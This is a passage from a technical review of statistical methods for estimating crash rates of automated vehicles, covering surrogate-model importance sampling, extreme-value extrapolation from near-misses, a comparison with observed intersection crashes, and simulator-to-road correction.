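where g is 1 if the GP predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling with the GP's predictions in place of most simulator runs.

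Moss and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that detects runways in camera images from a landing aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, and it settled after just over 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

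Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the main evidence of accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, the errors were between 0.1% and 0.7%. In another test, which used 90 runs on a problem with two separate failure regions, the error was 3.6% with all three rules and 94% with the boundary rule alone. A search that concentrates on one boundary can easily miss the other region.

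These results are strong, but they cover only two settings and a fairly common failure. Driving scenarios have many more settings, and a grid with 500 values for each of six settings would need about 16 million billion points. Other sampling methods avoid the grid, but the GP still has to learn the boundary. *AutoODD* (2025) notes that in high-dimensional spaces a GP often scores many directions as equally promising. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) adds that an estimate from a stand-in model is only as accurate as the model, and that this accuracy is hard to ensure when several road users interact.

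The estimate is also sensitive to how often each setting is assumed to occur. The runway study assumed that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees, the failure probability would be 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, the probability for the same detector would be 0.62%, more than four times as high.

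### From near-misses to crashes

Extreme-value theory extends the pattern of near-misses to events too rare to observe. An analyst chooses a measure of closeness with a known crash boundary, such as time to collision, which is zero at contact. The next step is to reverse its sign so that larger values are worse, and keep only the events beyond a threshold. The generalised Pareto distribution describes how far these events go past the threshold:

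P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). For a wide range of distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. The crash rate is then the rate of near-misses multiplied by the probability that the excess reaches the crash boundary.

A small change in the shape makes an enormous difference far from the data. With a scale of 1, the chance of an excess beyond 10 is:

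| Shape ξ | Chance of an excess above 10 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0, because the distribution ends at 5 |
| 0 | 0.000045 |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 |

The last two differ by a factor of 90. With 100 near-misses, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.1, so values of 0 and 0.2 are barely distinguishable.

The threshold is another source of error. A low threshold lets ordinary driving influence the fit, while a high one leaves few events. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) estimates the threshold from the data, along with the model's other parameters, because a subjective choice can bias the crash estimate.

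The same formula can describe the severity of anomalies, but no value of a standardised residual marks a crash, so extrapolating these residuals would estimate the rate of extreme anomalies rather than of crashes. Estimating the crash rate requires a physical measure such as time to collision or the gap to another vehicle. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work that applied extreme-value models to times to collision from automated vehicles' own sensor data in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

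### A comparison with observed crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such estimates with police-reported crashes at five intersections in Leeds. They simulated an hour of human-driven traffic five times for each intersection, using a model that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the near-misses in two ways, either to each hour separately, averaging the five predictions, or to all five hours pooled. These are the annual figures for four of the intersections:

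| Intersection | Observed crashes (95% interval) | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, pooled fit | Simulated crashes, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| D | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| E | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

At the fifth intersection, both predictions also fell inside the interval, so the separate fits were within the interval at all five intersections and the pooled fit at three. A conventional rule-based traffic model that was not calibrated to the intersections gave only zero or invalid predictions.

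The result is encouraging because the predictions used no crash data and both methods correctly ranked intersection D as the most dangerous. But the five intersections had only 17 crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen inside all five intervals. Liu and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour and multiplied by all 8,760 hours in a year, which treats every hour as rush hour. That should make the predictions too high, so their agreement with the crash record may partly result from errors that cancel out.

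Intersection B shows that the extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the fit. Pooling the same simulated hours instead of fitting them separately reduced the prediction from 1.79 to 0.01. In the pooled fit, the threshold was 1.4 seconds from a collision, and the distribution ended about 1.43 seconds beyond the threshold. With a shape parameter of −0.29 instead of −0.28, the distribution would have ended before reaching a collision, and the prediction would have been zero.

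The last column of the table is based on simulated crashes. At intersection D, 27 vehicle-to-vehicle crashes in five simulated hours scale up to 47,304 a year, about 18,000 times the observed rate. The model's training data probably contained many near-misses but few or no crashes. A simulator can therefore produce realistic near-misses even when its crashes are unrealistic.

### Do near-misses and crashes share one tail?

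*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extreme-value extrapolation assumes the process behind near-misses continues smoothly up to collision. The assumption fails if near-misses and crashes have different causes, as with the alert and distracted drivers compared earlier. If a policy's near-misses come mostly from late braking and its crashes from missed detections, the tail of the near-miss distribution contains little information about the crashes.

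Analysts can partly test the assumption by fitting the distribution to the milder near-misses and predicting how many severe ones will occur in new data. Even a correct prediction supports the extrapolation only up to the severity of the worst near-miss, so a full test needs crashes from many places, preferably with a separate analysis for each type of crash. Liu and colleagues couldn't analyze the types separately because their crash records didn't list crash type.

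### The gap between simulator and road

Crash estimates from simulation assume that the simulator reproduces sensors, vehicle movements and other road users accurately enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. A simulated car may crash because a computer-controlled driver pulls out in a way that no person would, or avoid a crash because its camera never has sun glare.

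More runs don't remove such errors, and a large number of test cases can be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example with only four distinct scenarios and another 48 variants that differed only in objects irrelevant to the driving policy. It also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real outcomes.

A direct test repeats real drives in the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, and use the paired results to correct its errors. If F is a real measurement and G its simulated counterpart, the estimate is

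average of (F − βG) over the paired drives + β × average of G over the extra simulations

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. If the simulator always overstates the distance to the nearest vehicle by a metre and β is 1, the paired drives subtract that metre again.

With 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations, the method reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. In another test, on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. A simulator whose results correlate weakly with real ones therefore helps little, but it doesn't bias the estimate much either.

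This protection doesn't extend to rare crashes. If none of the 138 real drives includes a crash, F is zero every time, and the data can't show whether simulated crashes correspond to real ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance, not the tail. Paired drives can still test the simulator's sensors and traffic in ordinary conditions, and engineers can add recorded near-misses and test-track emergencies to check more extreme ones. Betschinske and colleagues found substantial weaknesses in every shortcut they reviewed and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.
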